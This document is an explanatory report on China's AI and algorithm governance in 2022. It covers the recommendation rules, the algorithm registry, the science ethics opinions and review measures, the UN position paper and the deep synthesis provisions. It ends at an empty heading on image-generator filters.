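# AI safety and governance in China in 2022, before ChatGPT

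## What rules and institutions did China have for AI when 2022 began?

China's first binding national rules on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) date from 2021 and 2022. The earliest, the recommendation rules, cover algorithms that select or rank what people see online. Four agencies signed them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect two months later. During 2022, party and state offices completed three more documents. The ethics opinions are national guidance on the ethics of science and technology. China submitted the position paper, on the ethical governance of AI, to a United Nations arms-control meeting in Geneva. The deep synthesis provisions regulate the use of deep learning and similar methods to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis". Officials signed these provisions five days before the American company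 OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, timing that *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes as particularly poor.

In 2017 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, set a timetable for this work in its New Generation AI Development Plan, which was mostly a programme for promoting the industry. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, an analysis by the German China-research institute MERICS, the plan also aimed for a first set of laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025 and a comprehensive system by 2030. The main dates of 2022 fall early in that schedule.

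| Date | Document or event |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2022 | Draft deep synthesis provisions |
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation rules in force |
| 20 March 2022 | Ethics opinions |
| August 2022 | First public filings in the algorithm registry |
| 16 November 2022 | Position paper |
| 25 November 2022 | Signature of the deep synthesis provisions |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| 11 December 2022 | Publication of the deep synthesis provisions |
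| 10 January 2023 | Deep synthesis provisions in force |

The table does not include "generative AI" because it was not yet a common policy term. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, explains "deep synthesis" as what people today call generative AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, used a third term, "AIGC", for much the same thing in its *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper*, which it wrote before ChatGPT came out.

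China had large language models. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. The largest conventional one, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, had 260 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). In January 2023, they found only four models or model platforms that the public could access. One was GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model that Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI trained between 6 May and 3 July 2022 and then released for download. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *GLM-130B* that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model, on a wide range of English tests.

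### Who governed AI

Two bodies handled most of China's AI governance. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) dealt with online services, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) dealt with research.

The CAC is both a party body and a state regulator. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an internet office created in May 2011 inside the propaganda system to clean up and manage online content. In 2014 it merged with the staff office of a party leading group on cybersecurity that Xi Jinping chaired. Since 2018 official lists have placed it under the party's Central Committee as "a single institution with two nameplates", one for the party and one for the state. Its director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the party's Central Propaganda Department. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two laws of 2021, on data security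 and on personal information, extended its powers well beyond online content. In 2022, after a review of more than a year, it fined the ride-hailing firm DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

Sheehan describes how the CAC used this position to make rules on algorithms. It got its concerns onto the party leadership's agenda and, once it had approval, wrote the drafts, often with help from experts at think tanks under other ministries. It brought in co-signatories only for the final version. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security signed both the recommendation rules and the deep synthesis provisions, while the market regulator signed only the recommendation rules. China's first AI rules cover news feeds and fake videos, rather than self-driving cars or the training of very large models, largely because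 the CAC exists to control online content.

MOST, which handles research and development, signed neither set of binding rules, but it wrote the first draft of the ethics opinions. It also runs the secretariat of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, a coordinating body with members from several institutions. According to China Daily's *National science and technology ethics committee* (2019), a top party reform body approved the plan for the commission on 24 July 2019. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that less than a year earlier, a Chinese scientist had said he had created the world's first genome-edited babies. The commission grew out of that scandal, and AI joined medicine and the life sciences among its concerns.

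The commission's level of authority is less clear. MOST's 2021 draft, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the highest advisory, review, regulatory and coordination body for research ethics. The final *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), from the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council, omit the word "highest" and task the commission with guiding, coordinating and promoting the ethics governance system. Both versions leave day-to-day work to MOST.

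The last of the four bodies is a committee of experts. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* records that MOST established it in 2019, and in June of that year it issued eight principles for "responsible" AI. Translators variously call it the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee, Expert Committee or Governance Committee. It writes and explains principles, and has no inspectors.

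This division of labour left a gap that matters for very capable AI. The binding rules on algorithms applied to services that reach people over the internet. A laboratory that trained a large model and kept it in-house had to obey the general data laws, but the only national texts specifically about its AI work were ethical guidance.

### How much force each kind of text has

In China's legal order, laws rank directly below the constitution. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes them, and the president signs them. Administrative regulations, which the State Council makes and the premier signs, rank next. In 2022 China had no law or administrative regulation specifically on AI.

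The recommendation rules and the deep synthesis provisions rank a step lower, as what Chinese lawyers call departmental rules. These are binding, but under the Legislation Law as it stood in 2022, a department could issue them only to carry out a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and could not add to anyone's obligations without such a basis. If a subject fell within the powers of two or more departments, they had to issue the rules jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. This is one reason several departments signed the algorithm rules. Sheehan adds a more political reason, that a ministry that has signed a rule has a stake in it and will help enforce it.

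DigiChina describes, but does not resolve, a doubt about the legal status of the CAC's rules. By definition, only State Council departments issue departmental rules, and the CAC has not formally been one since 2018. The 2021 personal information law also refers to "CAC provisions" instead of the usual "departmental rules". The CAC's rules may be becoming a new category of legislation. The doubt probably matters little for the two 2022 texts, because ministries that certainly have the power to make rules also signed them.

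"Opinions" belong to a very large class of official documents outside the Legislation Law. DigiChina says that opinions and notices from administrative agencies are not legally enforceable. Horsley, in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, writes that people nevertheless consider such documents generally binding, and that in 2018 the State Council had to forbid agencies from using them to create penalties or new duties without a legal basis. The two accounts are broadly compatible. Officials follow the instructions in an opinion, and companies and universities feel the effect when those officials write rules, award grants or carry out inspections.

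The central general offices of the party and the government issued the ethics opinions and instructed all regions and departments to implement them. The opinions therefore carry more political authority than anything a single ministry can issue, although a court would be able to enforce less of them than of a departmental rule.

Expert norms rank lower still. Unless an authority adopts them, their only weight comes from the committee's prestige and its link to MOST. A position paper for a UN meeting is outside this ranking because it is a statement of China's preferences to other governments and places no duty on any Chinese company or laboratory.

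### The word *anquan*

Chinese uses the everyday word *anquan* (安全) for both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers distinguish. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a definition in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English readers saw a change of mission, but the usual Chinese translations of both names contain *anquan*.

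Zhao argues that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security but have to infer from context which one *anquan* means, and the context doesn't always make it clear. For example, the makers of a self-driving car may claim to have a remedy for every hazard they have identified, but an attacker could get past the signature check on a software update and change the threshold at which the car recognises an obstacle. Reviewers who are told only that there is "an *anquan* problem" may recheck the list of hazards and never consider an attacker. Zhao would like engineers to use *anbao* for security, while leaving the names of existing laws and standards unchanged.

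Translators render the same Chinese word as either "security" or "safety". CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* mostly uses "security". Its translation of a later draft standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, mostly uses "safety", even though the Chinese drafters' own English title has "security". How often "AI safety" appears in English translations of Chinese policy therefore depends partly on translators' choices.

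The third use of *anquan*, and the most important for the rules of 2022, is content security, which means keeping illegal or politically unwanted material out of what online systems show or generate. The recommendation rules require providers of influential algorithms to complete an "algorithm *anquan* self-assessment". By itself, that phrase could mean a check for hackers, for harm to users, or for forbidden content.

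People who follow Chinese AI policy still disagree about how to read the term. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes Sheehan's view that the ambiguous phrase has begun to cover international concerns, including existential ones. It cites a set of 2025 standards that requires developers to guard against 31 *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" first on the list, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Both sides have a point about the documents they cite, but those documents date from years after 2022. For the earlier texts, the sensible approach is to ignore the word and look at the harms the drafters listed next to it. Only those harms can show whether the drafters had in mind frontier risk, meaning catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse or loss of human control.

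### The Ethical Norms of 2021

The most detailed national text on AI ethics at the start of 2022 was the work of the expert committee. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), of 25 September 2021, covers everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. It has six basic requirements:

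- advance human welfare
- promote fairness and justice
- protect privacy and security
- keep AI controllable and trustworthy
- strengthen accountability, with humans bearing final responsibility
- improve people's knowledge of ethics, which includes neither underestimating nor exaggerating ethical risks

The *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, then sets out eighteen specific requirements. Five are for people who manage AI, such as officials and planners, and include monitoring risks systematically and setting up early warning. Four are for researchers, who should use better data, reduce bias, include ethics review in data collection and algorithm development, and gradually make it possible for outsiders to verify, audit and predict their systems. Another four require suppliers to tell users that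 a product contains AI, offer an easy way to switch it off, and prepare emergency plans so that someone can step in when a system fails. The last five cover the use of AI and include a ban on using it to endanger national security or public safety.

The fourth basic requirement contains the sentence most like later debates about AI risk. Humans must have full power to decide, may refuse an AI service, and may withdraw from an interaction or stop the system at any time. AI must remain "always under human control". CSET's English translation of the committee's text gives people a right to "terminate" the operation of an AI system, while the version in AGORA gives them a right to "suspend" it and requires the control to be "meaningful", a word also used in arguments over autonomous weapons.

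The committee wrote mainly about a person's rights against a service, such as the right to refuse it or stop using it. The clause that AI must always stay under human control does, on its face, cover a system capable enough to resist being switched off. But the Norms don't provide a test for control, set a capability threshold at which extra care begins, or describe how control might be lost.

CSET's editors point out in their introduction that the committee specified no means of enforcing the Norms and no punishment for violating them. AGORA mistakenly labels the Norms as "proposed" and not yet enacted, although under Article 25 they apply from the day of publication. Article 24 invites ministries, companies, universities and associations to write more specific norms of their own if they see a need.

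## What did the 2022 ethics documents ask of Chinese researchers and of other governments?

The ethics opinions of March 2022 gave institutions a duty to check research, gave officials a duty to supervise those institutions, and set penalties, all of which the expert committee's Norms lacked. The opinions cover all of science and technology and mention AI three times, always after the life sciences and medicine. They apply to AI a method familiar from medical research, in which a committee inside the institution examines a project before it begins.

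### The ethics opinions

The opinions set out five principles. Research should advance human wellbeing. It should respect the right to life, which includes privacy, informed choice for participants and humane treatment of laboratory animals. It should treat social groups fairly, keep risks under reasonable control, and be open, with some mechanism for disclosing projects that raise major ethical issues. Under the principle on risk, which comes closest to AI safety, researchers should assess uncertainty objectively, guard against misuse and avoid endangering social, public, biological or ecological security. The principle does not mention losing control of a system.

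Institutions must set up an ethics review committee if they work in a field such as the life sciences, medicine or AI and their research involves an ethically sensitive area. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), gives these two conditions in a row, with no "or" between them. CSET's translation adds an "or", which would mean that every AI laboratory in China needed a committee from March 2022. The same Chinese sentence appears in the following year's review rules, MOST's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), and there CSET translates it with "and". Jiang's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (2023) also reports that AI institutions need a committee if their research subjects are "ethically sensitive".

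The narrower reading is almost certainly right. Other universities, institutes and companies were to set up committees as their circumstances required. The opinions do not define "sensitive", so an AI laboratory had considerable freedom to decide that its work was not sensitive.

Institutions had to carry out an ethical risk assessment or review of their research, whether or not they had their own committee. Projects involving people or laboratory animals needed a committee's approval, and an institution that could not run its own committee had to use an outside one.

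The opinions called for a second layer of oversight for the riskiest research. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission was to draw up a list of high-risk activities, and anyone who wanted to carry one out would have to register it. Outside experts would re-examine the decision of the institution's ethics committee, and the institution would have to track the work and prepare for accidents. The opinions did not include a list, but one was published in October 2023.

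Institutions investigate their own violations first, but a higher authority investigates when the institution or its head is the suspect. The possible penalties are an order to correct or stop the work, repayment of funding, loss of awards and professional qualifications, and a temporary ban on government-funded research. Party members also face party discipline. The opinions require all of this to follow existing law, so each penalty presumably needs a basis in another rule or a funding contract. Most of these penalties would hurt a scientist who depends on state grants far more than a company that pays for its own research.

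MOST's July 2021 draft, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), was harsher on individuals than the final text. It allowed permanent bans from state-funded projects, and even from the relevant kind of research. The final text dropped both bans but is firmer on other points. The draft only proposed to study a high-risk list and explore registration, and it required committee approval for work on people or animals only where the ethical risk was high.

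The title also changed, from "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions", which CSET's translators call a downgrade in authority. University leaders probably paid less attention to the title than to the rank of the offices that issued the final text.

### A dialogue model in mid-2022

On 22 March 2022, two days after the opinions appeared, China Science Daily published a commentary by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of the expert committee behind the 2021 Norms. In the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's English version, *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology*, Zeng writes that AI research had no clear system of ethics review. He urges AI institutions to consider setting up committees as soon as possible to oversee high-risk applications. He calls it "debatable" whether low-risk AI research needed full review at that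 stage and suggests exploring a filing system instead.

Suppose that a university laboratory was training a dialogue model in June 2022. It used conversations from the internet, a state grant, student volunteers who rated the model's answers, and a partner university abroad. Several duties already applied:

- The laws on data security and personal information covered the conversations.
- The opinions required a risk assessment or a review, and research "involving humans" needed a committee's approval. They did not explain whether rating a chatbot's answers counted.
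- The funding body was supposed to supervise ethics from the call for proposals to the final assessment.
- The project had to pass ethics review in the partner's country as well as in China.
- The 2021 Norms added their non-binding requests to researchers, such as reducing bias.

The opinions gave the laboratory much less guidance on procedure. They did not say how many people should sit on a committee, how long it had to decide, or what it should look for in a language model. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (Gu Yang, You Pengfei and colleagues, 2023), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes the opinions and the Science and Technology Progress Law as broad guidance with few provisions that people could apply in practice. The opinions also set no capability threshold, so the model's size and ability made no difference. If the laboratory had later opened the model to the public, the deep synthesis provisions,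 which include their own duty on ethics review, would have applied from January 2023.

### What provinces and cities did that year

On 8 July 2022, the inland province of Jiangxi issued a plan for carrying out the opinions, *江西省关于加强科技伦理治理的实施意见* (2022). The plan provided for a provincial ethics committee, with an office run by the science and technology department, and for separate committees in sensitive fields, including AI, where needed.

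The standing committee of the People's Congress in Shenzhen, the southern technology hub, adopted rules specifically for AI on 30 August 2022, and they took effect on 1 November. According to CSET's translation, they require the city government to set up an AI ethics committee to work on norms, publish guidelines and assess how companies follow them. High-risk applications must be assessed in advance. Low- and medium-risk ones need only be disclosed beforehand and tracked afterwards, which is close to the filing system that Zeng had suggested. The city left the details of the risk levels to later measures.

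The Shenzhen rules also require AI companies to put ethics into their professional codes and staff training. Developers must assess how their products might harm national interests, public security, commercial order or personal rights. Prohibited conduct includes discriminating by race or gender and using algorithms to charge some customers more than others. These are harms from products already on sale, as one would expect in a law to promote an industry. The Shenzhen municipal government issued its plan for carrying out the ethics opinions themselves, *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024), two years later.

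Shanghai's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* came into force on 1 October 2022. Much of the text concerns chips, funding, land and recruitment, but it also requires departments to carry out security inspections of AI applications.

### The review rules of 2023 and 2026

MOST and nine other bodies, including the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, set out the missing review procedure in the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023. A review committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, people with a background in ethics or law, and outsiders. It normally has 30 days to decide, and two-thirds of the members present must approve the decision. It checks approved projects again, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or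 end them.

Under these rules, work on the dialogue model now counts as research involving people if it uses personal data. The committee must check that data is handled lawfully and that algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. If the ethical risk is minimal, two members can do a simplified review, which is less demanding than the full review that Zeng doubted but more demanding than a filing.

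The measures also include the high-risk list, with seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts. Four are in biology and medicine, such as work on the genes of human embryos. The other three can involve AI:

- human-computer systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithmic models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness
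- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

A dialogue model for the general public could well count as one that can mobilise opinion. The entry on autonomous systems comes closest to frontier risk, but it depends on where people use a system rather than on the system's general capability. It would clearly cover software that controls a vehicle in traffic, but whether it would cover a very capable model that a company uses only for its own research is much less clear.

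The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued rules specifically for AI on 20 March 2026, exactly four years after the opinions, with immediate effect. The ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the measures as building on the opinions, which set the overall design, and the general procedures of 2023. The full text, which the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprinted in *清风物语* (2026), has seven principles. Five are the same as those in the opinions. The other two, protecting privacy and keeping AI controllable and trustworthy, match items in the 2021 Norms.

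Applicants now have to describe their algorithms, data sources, test methods and intended users. Committees ask whether a system remains reliable in extreme conditions, whether its users can control and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developers have an emergency plan. An institution without a suitable committee can use a service centre instead, but the same centre cannot carry out both the first review and the expert re-examination of a project. The requirement to have a committee refers to the 2023 measures, so the condition about sensitive research presumably still applies.

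Article 26 exempts a project from the expert re-examination if it already goes through registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and if that process includes ethics among its conditions. For many public chatbots, the internet regulator's procedures may therefore replace the extra review proposed in the opinions.

Practice still lags behind these texts. Xia, Wang and Ge (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, surveyed 313 institutions and found some progress, but also incomplete rules, ineffective reviews and weak monitoring of risks. They found that companies urgently needed to improve. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme for AI ethics review in selected provinces, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

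### The position paper

The position paper addressed other governments. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted it on 16 November 2022 to the annual meeting of member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Xinhua, 2022). This treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, so its meeting was an odd place for a paper about research ethics and personal data.

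Continuity is the most likely reason for the choice. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under the convention for years, and Li had submitted a paper on military AI to its review conference in December 2021. *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao Jia, 2021) describes that paper as China's first position paper on the subject and the first of its kind under the convention. *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) asks countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, to keep weapon systems under human control and to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It accepts that countries will keep developing advanced weapons. It also asks them to observe national or regional ethical norms for AI, a request that the 2022 paper cites as its starting point.

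The central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) groups its requests under four headings, none of which mentions weapons.

The section on regulation asks governments to write ethical rules for AI, decide who is accountable, set up ethics review and early warning, and manage risks by tier and category, in ways that suit their own culture and stage of development. The section on research and development asks governments to make developers improve their data, reduce bias, and make their systems more transparent and predictable. Developers should also avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences, and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

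Under "utilization", which covers AI products, governments should prohibit unlawful uses, evaluate products before people use them, prepare emergency mechanisms and compensation, and protect personal data. Under "international cooperation", they should share the benefits of AI, write rules together, and work towards an international agreement on AI ethics that respects different countries' practices.

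Much of this came from Chinese documents of the previous fourteen months.

| Request in the position paper | Earlier Chinese text |
|---|---|
| Agile governance and early warning of risks | Ethics opinions, March 2022 |
| Ethics review in every partner country | Ethics opinions, March 2022 |
| AI always under human control | Ethical Norms, September 2021 |
| Ethics review of data collection and algorithm development | Ethical Norms, September 2021 |
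| No premature use of technologies with serious consequences | Military AI paper, December 2021 |
| Management by tier and category | Military AI paper, December 2021 |

"Agile governance" means adjusting rules quickly as a technology changes. The paper asks governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios", which is probably the official English for a stock expression in the ethics opinions. CSET translates that expression literally as "bottom-line mindset". The opinions apply it to research of every kind, so the English phrase may not refer specifically to catastrophe, though an English reader may take it that way.

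The requests about human control and premature use are better evidence of concern about powerful systems, and they go further than anything in the opinions. But the paper does not describe how people might lose control or how a government could tell that a technology was not ready.

Under the last heading, China also calls on governments to oppose "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. Less than six weeks earlier, on 7 October 2022, the United States had restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The sentence reads like a reply, though the paper names neither the United States nor chips. The 2021 paper had already objected to "man-made barriers" in science and to stretching the idea of national security too far, so China held this position before the controls, which probably made it more urgent.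 Zhu and Chen draw a similar connection in *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, an article from Tsinghua University. They list the American "small yard with high fence", a policy of guarding a few key technologies very closely, among the obstacles to global AI governance, and then present China's ethics opinions as part of its response to such difficulties.

The paper commits China to very little. Almost every request begins with "governments should", and none has a deadline, a reporting duty or a way to check compliance. China could also say it was already doing much of what it asked, since it had taken many of the requests from its own policies. The clause about respecting each country's practices would let any government keep its own approach.

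Zeng Yi (2022), in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, defends the paper as an account of China's own practices and views and a call for global consensus based on mutual respect. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that China wanted to help form international plans for AI governance that had broad agreement (Global Times, *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance*, 2022). On this view, it is reasonable to start with a text that any government could accept and add detailed obligations later.

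The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's main AI proposal that year, repeats whole phrases from the 2022 text about clarifying responsibilities and answering ethical concerns at home and abroad. In July 2026 China released an action plan on international AI ethics that again calls for agile governance, risk control by tier and category, and measures suited to national conditions. China also promises in the plan to cooperate with developing countries and share tools for explaining AI systems and reducing bias, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

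## How did China regulate algorithms and AI-generated media in 2022?

Unlike the ethics documents, which dealt mainly with research, the CAC's binding rules dealt mainly with services open to the public. The first set, the recommendation rules, does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". It covers news feeds as well as algorithms that generate content, filter search results or dispatch work, so it applies to most of what a large internet platform does.

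### The recommendation rules

Sheehan traces the rules to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao used software to choose which stories to feature, whereas with older media the party could always hold a person responsible for that choice. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its readers values. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, replied that month that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

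The content duties in the rules bring back something like an editor's role. In the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (*Translation*, 2022), providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and show suitable material in prominent places such as front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows. They must also enable staff to intervene manually, keep a database of features for recognising illegal and harmful material, and stop the spread of anything illegal and report it.

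Users gained some rights against the platforms. A provider must offer either recommendations that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, and must let users delete the tags it has attached to them. It must also give users an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. It may not use their shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, or design algorithms that lead them into addiction or overspending. The August 2021 draft also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final text does not.

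Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that set orders, pay and hours. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that these protections resulted from public anger over a September 2020 article in the magazine *Renwu*. The article described how the algorithms of two delivery apps, Meituan and Ele.me, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and drove against traffic, and some died.

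Article 20 doesn't set a minimum wage or delivery time, but an engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan later claimed that its system estimates four delivery times and uses the longest. Anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still gruelling. The police had often detained the leaders of riders' strikes.

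The rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about US$15,000 at the time), which is trivial for a large platform. In serious cases, officials can also order a platform to suspend updates, which would do much more harm to its business. For breaches of the main content duties, the rules refer officials to other laws.

### The algorithm registry

Article 24 created the algorithm registry. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", terms the rules do not define. Providers have 10 working days after launching a service to file basic facts about the algorithm and a self-assessment report. On paper, officials only have to check that the filing is complete. If it is, they have 30 working days to issue a number and publish the entry.

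The idea of an algorithm registry had at least two possible sources. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, called for one in 2016, after the death of a student who had received bogus medical treatment he found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. That directory helps citizens oversee their government, while the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives more information to the state than to the public.

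The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found that most filings were a single page with six short answers. The social media platform Weibo explained its "hot search" list in terms that someone who had never seen the algorithm could have guessed. It said the list added search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplied the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient".

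The registry's user manual, which anyone could download, showed that companies were telling the CAC considerably more. Its screenshots show that companies were asked to give the name and source of every training dataset, open-source or self-built, and to say whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. Companies also had to upload the security self-assessment as a file that the public cannot see. Other screens have headings such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual does not show what companies had to enter there. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the state received the algorithms themselves or their code, which some observers had expected.

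They doubted whether officials could use the information companies gave them. In one reported meeting, ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors and simplified language. Even experts often can't say why a deep-learning system produced a particular result, so a list of the system's datasets reveals little about how it will behave.

Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was worth building. They argued that officials had not known what information they lacked, and that a thin outline of the country's influential algorithms would show them where to ask for more. They compared the registry with China's early internet controls, which many people dismissed as clumsy and futile before the government gradually tightened them. Their prediction, made in December 2022, has held up well. Within a year, regulators were using the filing process to delay the release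 of chatbots.

### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

The second set of rules began with a video posted in February 2019, in which an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" put the actress Yang Mi's face over that of another actress, Athena Chu, in a clip from a 1994 television drama. It went viral, and within two days he had removed it and apologised. In April, after some ministries raised the problem of face-swapping, a subcommittee of the legislature proposed banning the use of information technology to fabricate a person's likeness.

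In August 2019 Zao, an app that let anyone swap faces, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. People worried about privacy and fake videos. That November, the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video that banned using deep learning for fake news and required clear labels on "false audiovisual information". Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to Zao, with vague scope and requirements.

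Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat as well as film and games businesses, had a commercial interest in how officials viewed AI-generated media. In May 2020 its research institute argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for all such media and gave useful products a bad reputation, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged fraud and misinformation, but advised governments not to rush into regulation.

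In December 2020, the party Central Committee's five-year outline for building a society based on law called for rules on recommendation algorithms and "deepfakes". The CAC instead used the term "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft, published in January 2022. Sheehan could not establish how the term got there. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or the drafters may have picked it up from policy debates.

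The change may have backfired on Tencent. Its report had described many kinds of generated media, including text, to show how useful the technology was. The CAC's definition was just as wide, so a rule that began with face-swapping also covered text generation. Officials may have intended a wide rule anyway.

The harms that the CAC's drafters listed in their explanatory note all concern what people do with generated content. According to the note, criminals were using the technology to spread illegal information, damage reputations and impersonate people for fraud, and some of this endangered national security and social stability (Chinese text reprinted below the English draft in Creemers 2022, *Translation*).

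### The draft and the final text

AGORA provides an English version of the final text, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The main changes from the draft were as follows.

| Subject | Draft, January 2022 | Final text, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that supply the technology | Counted as providers | A separate group, "technical supporters" |
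| Visible labels | On all the listed kinds of content | On those kinds if they might confuse or mislead the public |
| Unlabelled content | Provider must stop its spread until labelled | No such duty, but nobody may remove or hide a label |
| Filing in the registry | Providers in general | Providers able to influence opinion or mobilise people, and technical supporters |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | None of its own |

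Most of these changes helped companies. Dropping the duty on unlabelled content mattered less than it seems, because Article 9 of the recommendation rules already required platforms to label such material before spreading it further. The missing fines are harder to explain, since the recommendation rules have the same legal rank and include fines of exactly that size.

The final text is stricter than the draft in other places. It adds harming "the image of the nation" to the prohibited uses and requires providers to have an ethics review system. Its definition also names image generation, where the draft had mentioned only enhancing and repairing images, probably because public image generators had spread quickly during 2022.

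### How the deep synthesis provisions work

Three groups have duties. Providers offer a service to the public, technical supporters supply the technology behind it, and users make or spread content with the service. If a start-up builds an app on another company's model, the start-up is the provider and the other company is the technical supporter. Most duties fall on the provider, but the technical supporter shares the duties on training data, algorithm checks, security assessment and filing.

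Before letting people publish anything, the provider must verify who they are, for instance through a mobile phone or identity card number (Article 9). It must review, by machine or by hand, what users put in and what the system produces (Article 10). If it finds illegal or "negative" information, it must deal with it, keep records and report it to the authorities, and it can warn the user or close the account.

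Article 14 deals with the problem Face Change Bro had raised. A provider whose tool edits faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is edited and to get that person's separate consent. The provider does not have to check that users did so.

Articles 15 and 20 require security assessments. Article 15 applies to tools that generate or edit faces and voices, or objects and scenes that might affect national security or the nation's image. Companies can do this assessment themselves or hire a professional body. Article 20 applies to new products and functions that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and leaves the assessment method to other state rules.

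Article 16 requires providers to add a technical mark, in practice a digital watermark, to everything their services generate. The mark must not interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a visible label if the content might mislead the public and belongs to a listed type, such as text that imitates a human writer, synthetic voices, swapped faces or realistic virtual scenes. For other content, the visible label is optional, but providers must give users a way to add one. Article 18 forbids anyone from removing, altering or hiding the marks.

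Article 19 requires providers that can influence public opinion to file in the registry, and technical supporters must do the same. Article 13 requires app stores to check the filings. Under Article 21, inspectors who find serious risks can require a service to stop registering new users or updating its information. Article 22 leaves penalties to other laws and regulations, so officials can fine a company only if it has breached one of those, such as the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law.

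### Filters in image generators

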